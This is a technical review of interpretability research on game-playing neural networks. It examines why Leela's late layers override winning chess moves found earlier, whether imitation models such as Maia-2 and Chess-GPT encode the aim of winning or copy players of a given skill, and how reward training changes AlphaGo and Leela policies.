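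Readings like these can mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gives implausible answers for some language models. Layers may also represent the same feature in different ways, so an output head built for the last layer can misread an earlier one. To address this, the paper trains a translator for each layer to match the final output. That wouldn't help with forgotten puzzles, because the translator would learn to remove the disagreement between earlier layers and the final output that researchers want to study.

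The readings from Leela's second-to-last layer are at least a competent policy. They gave the right move in 76.7% of a large set of hard puzzles that Leela solves.

### What Leela forgets

Sandmann and colleagues started from the same Lichess puzzles as Jenner's team and also used a weak network to remove the easy ones. They counted a puzzle as forgotten if the right first move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the output, and if Leela gave more than half its probability to each of the solver's later moves. The second condition ensured that Leela could finish the winning line after the first move was played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and a similar selection of puzzles that Leela solves left 23,601.

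The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. Leela outputs a quiet move instead in 68.3% of these puzzles. Forgetting is fairly rare in a less selective set of 10,000 general puzzles. Leela solved 88.6% of them, and the paper's figures imply that it forgot about 450.

In the paper's main example, Black can force checkmate in two moves. Black's queen captures on f1 with check, White's king recaptures, and Black's rook moves from d8 to d1 for checkmate. The table shows the probability of several first moves at different layers, where layer 0 is the first of Leela's 15.

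| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen captures on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen captures on h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook moves to d7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

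The last three moves all lose. Stockfish rates Black as more than four pawns behind after any of them.

After layer 0, four queen captures shared 98% of the probability, and three of them lose badly. Leela's early layers seem to favour captures in general, and one of these captures happened to be right, so the 45.7% at layer 0 isn't evidence that Leela had solved the puzzle. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so a layer that favoured such moves in general would often favour the right one without having solved the puzzle.

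At layer 12, the other captures nearly disappeared and the winning one rose to 88.3%. This layer also contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square.

### Was look-ahead still working?

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the square of the follow-up move again had an unusually large effect. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, it lowered the right move's probability further than 95% of patches to random squares did. A probe predicted the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

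In the example, removing the single attention weight in L12H12 that links the two squares lowered the winning capture's output probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So information about the coming checkmate was still raising that probability, but other influences outweighed it.

They also tested how often the middle layers' preference depended on this link. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. After they removed the one weight, the right move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights instead. Also removing the matching weight in a second head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%.

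These are lower bounds, since the information can take other routes. But in many puzzles, a middle layer may have preferred the right move mainly for some simpler reason. The evidence that Leela had information about the winning line is therefore good for the set as a whole but weaker for any particular puzzle.

### Steering against caution

To see what replaced the winning moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features of a position each layer's preferred moves tend to improve. They used the handwritten evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine, which score things like king safety and threats to pieces. For a term c and a layer that gives move m probability π(m), the layer's preference is

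Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)].

If a layer gives 75% probability to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 25% to one that lowers it by 20, its preference for king safety is +10. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that made threats and exposed the opponent's king. The late layers put more weight on moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

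The researchers then calculated which small change to the activations would most reduce the final policy's preference for a given term. They averaged this direction over many ordinary positions and added it to all 64 squares. The best setting was a change at layer 13 that reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on Leela's choice of move. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On the 10,000 general puzzles, Leela solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. Adding random directions helped much less.

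Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore forgotten moves. Every puzzle contains a win, usually a forcing one, so bolder play will help for much the same reason that telling a student "there's a tactic here" helps. The improvement therefore may not mean that caution had suppressed the winning moves.

A simpler explanation is that steering just promotes captures and checks. Terms that separated these moves from others tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related terms worked clearly better than this correlation predicts, and the fourth, the player's own king safety, worked only slightly better.

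Another result supports a late override. Steering the network at layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king also recovered many forgotten puzzles, but it barely changed the readings from the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain appeared in the last layer, which pushed the right move down less than before. How the last layer makes play more cautious is still unknown. The causal tests covered only one network, although forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks.

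### A win that the value head recognises one move later

The value head appears to be more accurate than the policy. Sandmann and colleagues had Leela evaluate the positions that followed different moves. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the right move as better for the player than the position after Leela's own choice. Yet in the puzzle position itself, it gave the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%.

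| Average | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Winning chance in the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Winning chance averaged over the policy's moves | 23.0% | 70.4% |
| Winning chance after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The *Bellman equation* explains how both results can be true. For a player with policy π, the value of a position is the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by how often it plays them:

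V(s) = Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m).

On forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the right move an average probability of 16.9%. The chance of winning after that move is about 76%, so it contributes 12.8 percentage points to the overall chance of winning. The other moves add about 10 more, for the total of 23.0% in the table, which is close to the value head's direct estimate. Such a low estimate is reasonable for a player that finds the winning move only one time in six, even if the position is objectively winning.

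The equation holds only on average. In the checkmate example, the policy assigned the winning capture a probability of 5.8%. That alone should give Black a winning chance of almost 6%, but the value head estimated 1.4%.

The value head's estimate can also be wrong even when it agrees with the policy head. It was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and a search almost always finds these solutions. If the search plays the right move about 93% of the time (the share of visits that the move gets in the reconstruction described below), the player's winning chance should be roughly 0.93 × 76%, or 70%. By that standard, 21.6% is far too low, and the value head seems to have the same blind spot as the policy.

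The 97.0% comes from playing a move and running Leela again on the resulting position. Leela normally receives only the puzzle position. The result therefore shows that Leela's weights can recognise the win one move later, but not that this evaluation was present in the activations while the network was choosing. This distinction helps explain why Leela networks play better when a program compares the values of all their moves than when they play their policy's top choice.

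AlphaZero-style training doesn't directly make the policy and value heads agree, because the training loss has a separate term for each. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studied the consequences in noughts and crosses, a larger version of it, and Connect Four. In noughts and crosses, where every legal position could be checked, AlphaZero played perfectly with search, but its value head made many errors, mostly in positions that training had rarely visited. In some of these errors, the policy chose the winning move while the value head confidently predicted defeat.

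This contradiction is more direct than the one in Leela because both heads received the same position. It is also the reverse of Leela's, since the move was right and the evaluation was wrong. A network can therefore play a winning move without accurately estimating that it is winning.

Grupen and colleagues reduced the disagreement between the policy and the value head by up to 76% by sometimes choosing training moves from the value head's estimates. That figure is hard to interpret, and it is weaker evidence than the individual contradictions, because their measure compares the policy with probabilities computed from the values and deliberately spread across the moves. If one move wins and eight lose, perfectly accurate values of +1 and −1 give the winning move a probability of only 48%, so a policy that always plays it is scored as misaligned.

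Search can hide such errors. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse when it had to choose moves from its policy head alone. With Leela, a search that evaluates eight positions finds the right move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and one that evaluates 800 finds it in 97.8%. The search tries the sacrifice, uses the value head to evaluate the result and adjusts its visits accordingly. The value information then decides the move, but through a search program outside the network.

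### Did the training target ask for the wrong move?

Leela's policy learned to copy a search's visit counts rather than to solve puzzles, so if the search preferred safe moves in these positions, Leela would be imitating it faithfully by preferring them too. Before the November revision, Miłosz and colleagues took the forgotten puzzles as an example of a mismatch between copying a search and playing well without one.

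Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on every puzzle with its original training settings. On forgotten puzzles, the search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average and visited it most in 99.4% of cases, so a faithful copy of the search would have played it. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the reading from layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output was, as measured by the policy's training loss.

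This is strong evidence that the labels weren't the cause. However, the researchers guided the search with the finished network, whereas Leela's original training data came from an earlier one. An earlier network's search might have missed more of the sacrifices, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

The training objective is still partly responsible. These positions probably never occurred in training, and the loss is an average over the positions that did. A cautious habit that lowers the loss in ordinary games can therefore persist even if it gives bad answers in rare ones. The error is a failure to generalise to positions where a different answer would have had a lower loss.

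Leela's errors are both bad play and bad imitation, unlike Maia-2's blunders, which rightly predicted the mistakes of the weak players it was imitating.

### Information that doesn't decide

A network represents a goal only if information about the outcome helps select its move. In forgotten puzzles, Leela meets this condition only partly. The attention experiments show that information about the follow-up raises the winning move's probability, but a preference for safe moves can still outweigh it. A researcher who predicted from the look-ahead mechanism that Leela would play the checkmate in these puzzles would be wrong.

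Finding an accurate value estimate in a pure imitator would not show how it chooses its moves, because the estimate might be only one of many influences.

### Doesn't caution help to win?

The cautious preference may be part of Leela's strategy for winning. Most sacrifices in ordinary games are mistakes, and a network that can't calculate every line may do well to avoid them. The last layer is useful overall. In about 93% of the puzzles that Leela solves, its output was closer to the search's visit counts than the layer 13 reading was, although choosing puzzles that the output solves favours the output. The late layers also sometimes promote sacrifices. In one solved puzzle, a bishop sacrifice rose from 23% at layer 11 to 93% in the output, overtaking a simple capture.

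Training a network to be bolder can also backfire, as Miłosz and colleagues' puzzle-only training suggests. And the preference often puts the wrong move only narrowly ahead of the right one. In 71% of the puzzles that Miłosz and colleagues' starting network missed, the right move was its second choice, and retraining on game results made some of these moves its first choice.

But if caution were a means to winning, it should depend on what the player has to lose. In another forgotten puzzle, a rook sacrifice on g4 wins. Its probability reached 88% at layer 10 but fell to 12% in the output. Leela preferred two quieter rook moves, which Stockfish rates as leading to roughly equal positions. With a draw available, declining the sacrifice makes sense unless it works at least half the time.

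In the checkmate example, by contrast, the value head already rated Black as almost certain to lose, and it gave Black a 0.3% chance of winning after the queen retreated to c8. The capture on f1 would have been the better gamble even with a one-in-twenty chance of working, so a player choosing by the likely result should have captured. Leela retreated, as a player with a fixed dislike of giving up the queen would.

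One position isn't enough to tell which kind of player Leela usually is. Across the forgotten puzzles, the policy gave 28.3% of its probability to roughly level moves and 27.0% to moves that leave the player more than two pawns behind, so its caution sometimes preserves a likely draw but sometimes leaves it in a losing position anyway. Researchers could compare the late layers' shift towards safety in level and losing positions, matched for how promising the sacrifice looks at layer 12. If the shift is just as strong when the network is already losing, it is probably a habit that usually helps Leela win rather than a judgement about how to win from that position.

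## Does the network learn the game's aim or the player it copies?

In one chess puzzle, the player to move can give checkmate at once. When Tang and colleagues set Maia-2's rating input to 1100, the network gave the checkmate a probability of 22% and ranked a different move first. From 1500 upwards it ranked the checkmate first, and at 1900 the probability reached 45%. Maia-2 learned to predict people's moves, so if most 1100-rated players miss this checkmate, it is right to rank another move first, even though a player who wanted to win and saw the checkmate would always play it.

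Players make mistakes, so a network trained on their games could learn which moves win or which moves the player would choose. With Stockfish as the expert, the two rarely differ. With people, the difference depends on how good they are. Tang and colleagues compared Maia-2, which predicts human moves, with engines that play to win. The engine that best matched human moves, a version of Leela rated 1500, matched 40.5% of the moves of players rated up to 1600, against 51.7% for Maia-2. For players above 2000, the figures were 48.7% and 53.9%. Predicting the player instead of playing to win therefore raised the match rate by about 11 percentage points for the weaker group and 5 for the stronger one.

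### Working out who is playing

Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as an input. Chess-GPT receives only the text of the game so far, so any information it has about the players' strength must come from their earlier moves. An ideal predictor would average over the possible kinds of player:

P(a | s, g) = Σ_k P(k | g) · P(a | s, k),

where s is the position, g is the game so far and k is a kind of player. Suppose a pawn capture leads into a trap. Weak players fall for it 60% of the time and strong players 10%, and the two kinds are equally common. A network that can't tell them apart should give the capture 35%. If the earlier moves make it 90% likely that the player is strong, the prediction should drop to 15%. Knowing the kind of player for certain would cut the average cloning loss on this decision from 0.65 to 0.50. Training therefore pushes a copying network to estimate skill, although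 nobody asks it to.

Karvonen looked for such an estimate in an 8-layer and a 16-layer version of Chess-GPT. A probe for White's rating, applied between turns 25 and 35, had an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network. This is hard to interpret because most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a probe that always guessed the middle of that range would do quite well. Karvonen then gave the probe the easier task of telling players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks of the same sizes.

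Skill was easiest to read from the last layer, and the board from layer 12 of the larger network and layer 6 of the smaller one. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate affects the choice of move in its late layers.

In an earlier account of the project, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) acknowledges that the probe may detect something that only correlates with skill. An accurate record of the board would contain many such features, such as undefended pieces or an exposed king. An untrained network has no such record, so a probe on the trained network could beat this baseline by detecting those features alone.

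*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) trained a network on 5 million Othello games by artificial players that each favoured one corner. They played the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random move otherwise, so none of them was trying to win. A probe identified the favoured corner from the network with 99% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 93% on an Othello-GPT trained only on ordinary random games. Discs pile up in the favoured corner, so a probe can infer the player from any network that encodes the discs. The equivalent baseline for Chess-GPT would be a network trained on random legal chess games. It would encode the board, but encoding skill would not help it predict moves.

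### Turning the skill up and down

Changing the skill estimate is a better test than reading it. Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference as a skill vector:

x′ = x + α(x̄_strong − x̄_weak).

A positive α pushes the network towards strong players and a negative α towards weak ones. In each condition, the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated roughly 1300. Half the conditions used the normal starting position, and half began after 20 random moves. The table gives scores, counting a draw as half a win.

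| Network and start | Unchanged | Towards strong | Towards weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The drops on the right are weak evidence by themselves, because damaging a network also makes it lose, although Karvonen did check that over 98% of its moves stayed legal. The gains are more interesting, since damage rarely improves play. From the normal start, the larger network gained the equivalent of only 23 rating points, and some of that may be luck, because Karvonen reports the best of several settings. The network may have had little room to improve further. Its training games had an average rating of 1690, above its own level, so it was probably already predicting fairly strong players.

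After 20 random moves, the same network gained about 230 points. Random moves make both players look very weak, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as played by weak players. Chess-GPT then plays much worse than it can. A player trying to win would have no reason to play worse just because the game had started strangely.

Some of the lost strength surely comes from the unfamiliar positions. But the skill vector contains nothing about the particular position, and it restored half of the score lost after the random opening. Another of Karvonen's networks could help explain the rest of the loss. It was trained on 5 million games in which a 3200-rated Stockfish always played White against versions of itself rated from 1300 to 3200, so the games included no weak player as White. If this network also played much worse as White after a random opening, unfamiliarity would be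 the likelier cause, but if it still played well, Chess-GPT's decline would look even more like copying.

The skill vector improves play differently from a low sampling temperature. A low temperature favors the moves most common among the players the network is predicting, while the vector seems to change which players it predicts.

Steering sometimes works only partly. When Baldwin steered the Othello network from one corner towards another, the move favoured for the new corner could become the top choice, but the network still ranked the old corner's move above the other legal moves. No setting fully reversed the preference. Steering also disturbed the network's representation of the board, which later layers repaired, so the direction representing the player evidently overlapped with those representing the discs.

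### Does Maia-2 keep its knowledge when it plays badly?

Researchers can change the rating of the player Maia-2 imitates while keeping the position the same. Jiao and colleagues collected positions where the network blunders at its lowest rating but finds the best move at higher ones. In these positions, probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate at every rating. Probes fitted at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network stores the concepts in much the same form regardless of the rating of the player it is predicting.

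Maia-2's design makes this less surprising. A convolutional network first processes the board without the ratings. The ratings enter only in the two transformer blocks that follow, where they affect how attention combines the features the convolutional network produced. Those blocks add their results to the existing activations. All 172 concepts are facts about the current board, such as whether more pieces attack a knight than defend it. A low rating could remove these facts only if the two blocks erased information already in their input.

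Tang and colleagues had earlier probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position, which is closer to the aim of the game. After the two transformer blocks, the probes read this evaluation more accurately at high ratings than at low ones, but less accurately than before the blocks. The rating hardly affected how well they detected whether a player had two bishops or could capture the queen. So Maia-2's information about who is winning does seem to fade when it predicts weak players, but its information about the pieces doesn't.

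That could mean that a low rating weakens a goal of winning, but the way the value head was trained suggests a more ordinary explanation. It learned from the results of games between players of particular ratings. An extra rook nearly decides a game between masters, but beginners often lose the advantage, so their chance of winning also depends on factors such as how easy the advantage is to use. Even a network that estimated each player's chance perfectly would therefore match Stockfish's evaluation less closely at low ratings. Researchers could check this by fitting the probe to game results at each rating instead of to Stockfish's evaluations.

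### Who supplied the right answers?

Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's final layer, making a separate version for each of 71 concepts. They trained each version on positions where the best move dealt with that concept (by defending a threatened piece, for example). In the lowest rating band, Maia-2's share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

So the activations already held most of the information needed to pick out these moves, but that doesn't show that the network had identified them as the *best* moves. The new layer trained on hundreds of examples or more, each labeled with the right move, so it could learn that a threatened rook should move away even if nothing in the network represented that saving the rook helps to win. The labels supplied the preference for winning moves, which in DeepMind's value-based programs comes from the programmers' code.

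A variation on the experiment answers part of this objection. Jiao and colleagues trained the new layers only on activations from Maia-2's highest rating, where the network already chose the right moves. These layers still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so the relationship between the activations and the best move at the top rating mostly holds at the bottom. Maia-2's original final layer doesn't receive the rating directly, but it has to produce beginners' moves as well as experts' moves, so it must respond to whatever the rating changed earlier in the network. A layer trained only to produce the best move could learn to ignore those changes.

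But the new layers didn't transfer well between concepts. Outside the lowest rating band, a layer trained for one concept did worse on the others than the original layer had. If the activations contained a general score for how good each move is, a layer that learned to read it from positions with forks should also have helped with threatened rooks. This suggests that each layer learned a rule specific to its concept. However, retraining on one concept can also erase what a layer had learned about others, so a fairer test would train one layer on half of the concepts together and test it on the other half.

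Jiao and colleagues also tried steering, which doesn't change the network's weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of more interpretable features, and amplified the features associated with each concept. Maia-2 then found the best move in 42.7% of positions in the lowest band, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features. Below the rating at which Maia-2 would normally have found the right move, blunders fell from 52.5% of its moves to 32.1%. The researchers did use the right answers to training positions to choose how many features to amplify and how strongly, but a few settings can't teach a network much chess.

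The steering result is good evidence that information about a threatened rook, for example, affects the network's move, and that at low ratings it affects the move less than it could. But saving a rook is a means to winning, and none of the 172 concepts is winning itself. Jiao and colleagues also left out any concept that depends on planning several moves ahead.

### Deeper layers for stronger players

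Litman's finding that deeper attention heads matter more at higher ratings gives some idea of what a rating input changes inside Maia-3. As Monroe and colleagues describe, the network represents a rating r as a blend of two learned vectors:

e_r = (1 − r/5000) · e_weak + (r/5000) · e_strong.

At 700 the blend is 14% strong, and at 2500 it is half and half. If M_l is the total change in a move's score from removing the heads in layer l one at a time, then

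centre = Σ l · M_l / Σ M_l

is the average depth of the heads that matter for that move. The shifts between 700 and 2500 (0.88 layers for knight forks of king and queen, and just over half a layer for the other pieces) are sizeable in a network with eight layers.

The centre moved deeper with each of the 18 increases of 100 rating points, for all four pieces. Shuffling the ratings within each position 1,000 times showed that chance would very rarely produce shifts this large. These figures come from positions where the fork was Maia-3's top move at every rating, so a change in its preferred move can't explain them. Rising confidence in the fork can't explain them either, because the centre for the best alternative also moved 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper as the rating rose, even though that move's probability fell from about 14% to between 6% and 9%. Litman also checked the result with the logit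 lens and found that, at higher ratings, the fork's score reached three quarters of its final value later in the network.

Almost half of the shift for knight forks and more than half of the shift for pawn forks happened between ratings of 700 and 1000. The rating input therefore changes the depth of the computation most at beginner ratings. The measure covers only attention heads, not the feed-forward networks.

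One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total. One of these two appears to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could attack them. So Maia-3 seems to add to the method it uses for beginners when it imitates stronger players, rather than switch to a different one.

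If the deeper heads were computing who wins, sacrifices would be a natural place to see it, because a player has to look past the lost material to the result. Litman compared how far the centre moved for a puzzle's solution with how far it moved for the best other move in the same position. The difference was 0.51 layers for knight forks of king and queen, and indistinguishable from zero for sacrifices. This looks more like the use of heads that recognise particular tactics than a computation of who wins.

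### One weakened aim, or many players?

This evidence has two possible explanations. The network may have one store of chess knowledge that it uses as the player it is imitating would, in which case it need not represent winning as an aim. Or it may score every player's moves by how much they help to win, and give that score less weight when the player's rating is low.

The simplest version of a weakened aim doesn't explain Maia-2's predictions at low ratings. Suppose the network chose moves as MacDermott and colleagues' model players do, with a score W(m) for each move's chance of winning and a β(r) that grows with the rating. Even at a low β, the move with the highest score would still be the most likely. Yet at low ratings, Maia-2 ranks a blunder first in more than a million positions. Unless its scores are badly wrong in those positions, something else must favour the blunder.

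A version that survives adds a term N(m) for how natural a move looks to people of any strength:

log P(m | r) = N(m) + β(r) · W(m) + constant.

Suppose a blunder looks more natural than the best move by 1 unit, and its winning chance is 0.3 while the best move's is 0.7. At β = 1, the best move gets 35% of the two moves' combined probability. At β = 5, it gets 73%. Litman's heads fit this picture quite well, with the early head contributing to N and the deeper ones to W. They fit the other reading equally well if the deeper heads contribute what only strong players notice.

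Weak players might also share strong players' aim but calculate less. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) modelled human chess players this way. Every player in the model ran the same tree search with the same value estimates, and only the number of simulations differed. The number that best fitted people's moves rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. This model predicted 44.17% of moves, against 42.06% for plain imitation. A version that gave every player 100 simulations predicted 43.64%, so adjusting the search to the player accounts for only a quarter of the improvement.

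Jacob and colleagues' model and the formula with β predict different mistakes. In the formula, a player's errors depend on how much worse the wrong move is, while in the limited-search model they also depend on how hard it is to see that the move is worse. To test which fits Maia-2, researchers could sort its blunders by the number of moves it takes to punish them, holding the size of the blunder fixed. If a low rating makes Maia-2 worse mainly at avoiding blunders that take many moves to punish, the rating is probably limiting something like look-ahead, not the weight it gives to winning.

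Players' moves alone are not enough to determine their goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) models a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. Any pair that produces the person's behaviour is compatible with it. For example, a chess player who misses a checkmate may want to win but overlook it, or may see it but prefer to capture a queen first.

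Even if Maia-3 contained a score for winning, it would use the score only as much as the player it was predicting would. The network would then represent winning as part of how players behave, and matching their moves would still take priority over winning.

### Tests that could separate them

The formula with N and W makes a prediction that researchers can check from a network's outputs. For two moves a and b, let D_r be log P(a | r) − log P(b | r). The natural appeal of the moves cancels when we compare ratings, and so does W when we take a ratio:

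(D₁₅₀₀ − D₇₀₀) / (D₂₃₀₀ − D₁₅₀₀) = (β(1500) − β(700)) / (β(2300) − β(1500)).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the moves, so the ratio should be the same for every pair of moves in every position (leaving out pairs that hardly change). Testing this doesn't require knowing W. If the ratio varied widely, the rating couldn't just be scaling one score.

If W agreed with Stockfish about which move is best, that move's probability should rise at every step up in rating. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in about 27% of positions. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because Maia-2 learns a separate vector for each rating band, and a small irregularity in any of them would break the pattern. Maia-3's smooth blend would allow a fairer test.

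Passing the test would show that the network has a single score, but that score might measure how much strong players like a move instead of how likely the move is to win. Researchers could distinguish these by adding games by players who are trying to lose. Stockfish with its evaluations reversed could generate as many of these games as needed, and an extra input could mark which players are trying to lose. A network with a score for winning could copy them by giving that score a negative weight, so it should learn from relatively few games and handle tactics left out of those games. A network that only stored what various players tend to do would have to learn losing play as a new style.

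An easier test would use Chess-GPT. Karvonen measured how often the network won after a push towards weak players, but not whether its mistakes resembled theirs. If the skill vector represents a kind of player, this push should make the network better at predicting real beginners' moves. If the vector controls how much the network favours winning, a large enough push should produce moves that lose efficiently and that few beginners would play. Very large pushes made Chess-GPT output illegal moves and random characters, but this probably reflects the size of the push more than what the vector represents.

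## What changes when the network is trained to win instead of to copy?

Rewarding a network for wins should make it stronger without changing much else if copying has already given it the goal of winning. If copying has given it only habits, the reward should add something that researchers can find inside the network. A well-known early example of a network trained first to copy and then to win comes from Go.

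### AlphaGo's two policy networks

AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player without a handicap, began with a network trained to imitate human players. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained this 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted 57.0% of human moves in new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best network from any other group. They then took a second network with the same design, starting from the first network's trained weights, and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself.

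The two kinds of training change the weights in very similar ways:

imitation: change ∝ ∇ log P(a | s)

reward: change ∝ z · ∇ log P(a | s)

In the first line, a is the move a person played. In the second, a is the network's own move, and z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. The rewarded network therefore learns to repeat its moves from games it won and avoid its moves from games it lost. Training only on the wins would be behavioural cloning with the network's own winning games as examples. Training also reinforces blunders in games the network won, but over many games blunders turn up more often in losses.

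The rewarded network won more than 80% of its games against the imitator, a gap of about 240 rating points. Without any search, it also won 85% against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) compares this with a score of 11% for AlphaGo's imitator, but that score belongs to an earlier imitation network. The games between the two AlphaGo networks are therefore a better measure of the effect of reward.

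Even the 240 points may not all come from better judgement. The rewarded network sampled its moves from its output probabilities, and a network that plays this way can improve just by giving more probability to the moves it already ranks highest. To measure how large this effect can be in chess, Miłosz and colleagues lowered a Leela network's sampling temperature whenever its value head predicted the result with fairly high confidence. Its rating rose by 361 points with no change to its weights.

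Inside AlphaGo's search, the imitator was better than the rewarded network at suggesting moves. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people play a variety of promising moves, while reward favours the single best one. This fits the training objectives, since the cloning loss penalises a network for giving a low probability to any move that people play, whereas reward does not penalise it for neglecting a good second choice. For evaluating positions, however, a value network based on the rewarded network's games worked better than one based on the imitator's.

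### Rewarding Leela for playing well without search

Miłosz and colleagues started from BT4, a Leela network whose policy had learned to copy a search's visit counts. They had it play 1,024 games at a time against itself, choosing every move in a single forward pass, and updated it 2,000 times. This training covered about 2 million moves, far fewer than its original training.

For a move from position s to position s′, the training signal was

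A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v is the value head's estimate for the side to move. Suppose the network estimates its chances at 40%, makes a move, and then estimates the opponent's chances at 30%. The move has left it with 70%, so A is 0.30 and training makes the move more likely. The real result enters directly only when a move ends the game. Otherwise reward reaches the policy through the value head, which had learned from the results of earlier games and kept learning during the retraining.

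The researchers compared several ways of stopping the policy from settling too early on one move. They preferred a method that penalised the policy for abandoning moves the original network had rated highly. In the table, hard puzzles are those rated 2400 or above.

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, no restraint | 94.1% | 60.5% | +10 |
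| Self-play, bonus for spreading probability over all moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Self-play, penalty for abandoning the original's moves | 94.9% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Copying puzzle solutions, no self-play | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

With the preferred method, the network also solved 81% of forced checkmates in four, up from 77%. But playing strength barely changed. The best version overall gained only 17 rating points, and the ratings for the self-play versions are uncertain by about 8 points either way. Miłosz and colleagues trained each version once and tried many settings, so some of the 17-point gain is probably luck.

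The last row is the puzzle-only training described earlier, which involved no reward. That network scored only 22% against the one it started from.

Training with reward narrowed the network's play, as it did in AlphaGo. From the starting position, about 22,000 four-move sequences account for 95% of the original network's probability. After training to win with the penalty, about 1,400 sequences are enough, and without it, a single sequence has 99.9% of the probability. Training to win clearly caused this narrowing, but that isn't evidence of a new aim, because lowering an imitator's sampling temperature also narrows its play.

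### A new aim, or a new ranking?

Miłosz and colleagues checked which of 6,840 puzzle positions the retrained network got right after the original network had chosen a wrong move in each. The figures below hold for the preferred method and for a similar one that also kept the policy close to the original.

| Right move's original probability | Positions | Corrected by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 390 | None |
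| 5% to 15% | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 15% to 30% | 2,897 | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | 2,208 | About 41% |

Retraining corrected 29% of the errors where the original network had ranked the right move second, but none where it had ranked the right move sixth or lower. In the corrected positions, the original network's top-ranked move had typically been only 6.5 percentage points ahead.

It is tempting to conclude that reward only re-ranks what imitation has already supplied. But this kind of training would produce much the same pattern whatever was happening inside the network. On average, it pushes the score of a move m in proportion to

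π(m) · [Q(m) − V],

where π(m) is the move's current probability, Q(m) its value and V the average value of the network's choices. Suppose the right move is worth 0.9 and everything else 0.4. If the right move has a probability of 30%, V is 0.55 and the push is 0.105. If it has a probability of 2%, V is 0.41 and the push is about 0.010, less than a tenth as strong. A network can't learn much from a move it hardly ever tries, and here the training was also brief and held the policy near its starting point. With far more training, AlphaZero reached a high level from random parameters, with no human moves to re-rank, though it had a search to suggest better moves.

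Some individual positions give better evidence. Miłosz and colleagues show six puzzles that retraining corrected. In five of them, the original value head already rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network played. In one, the right move was a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in three. The value head gave the network a 100% score after the sacrifice and at most 62% after any alternative, but the policy ranked the sacrifice third. As in Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten puzzles, the network could recognise the win once the right move had been played. Retraining taught the policy to choose that move, which is still a form of copying, with the value head as the expert.

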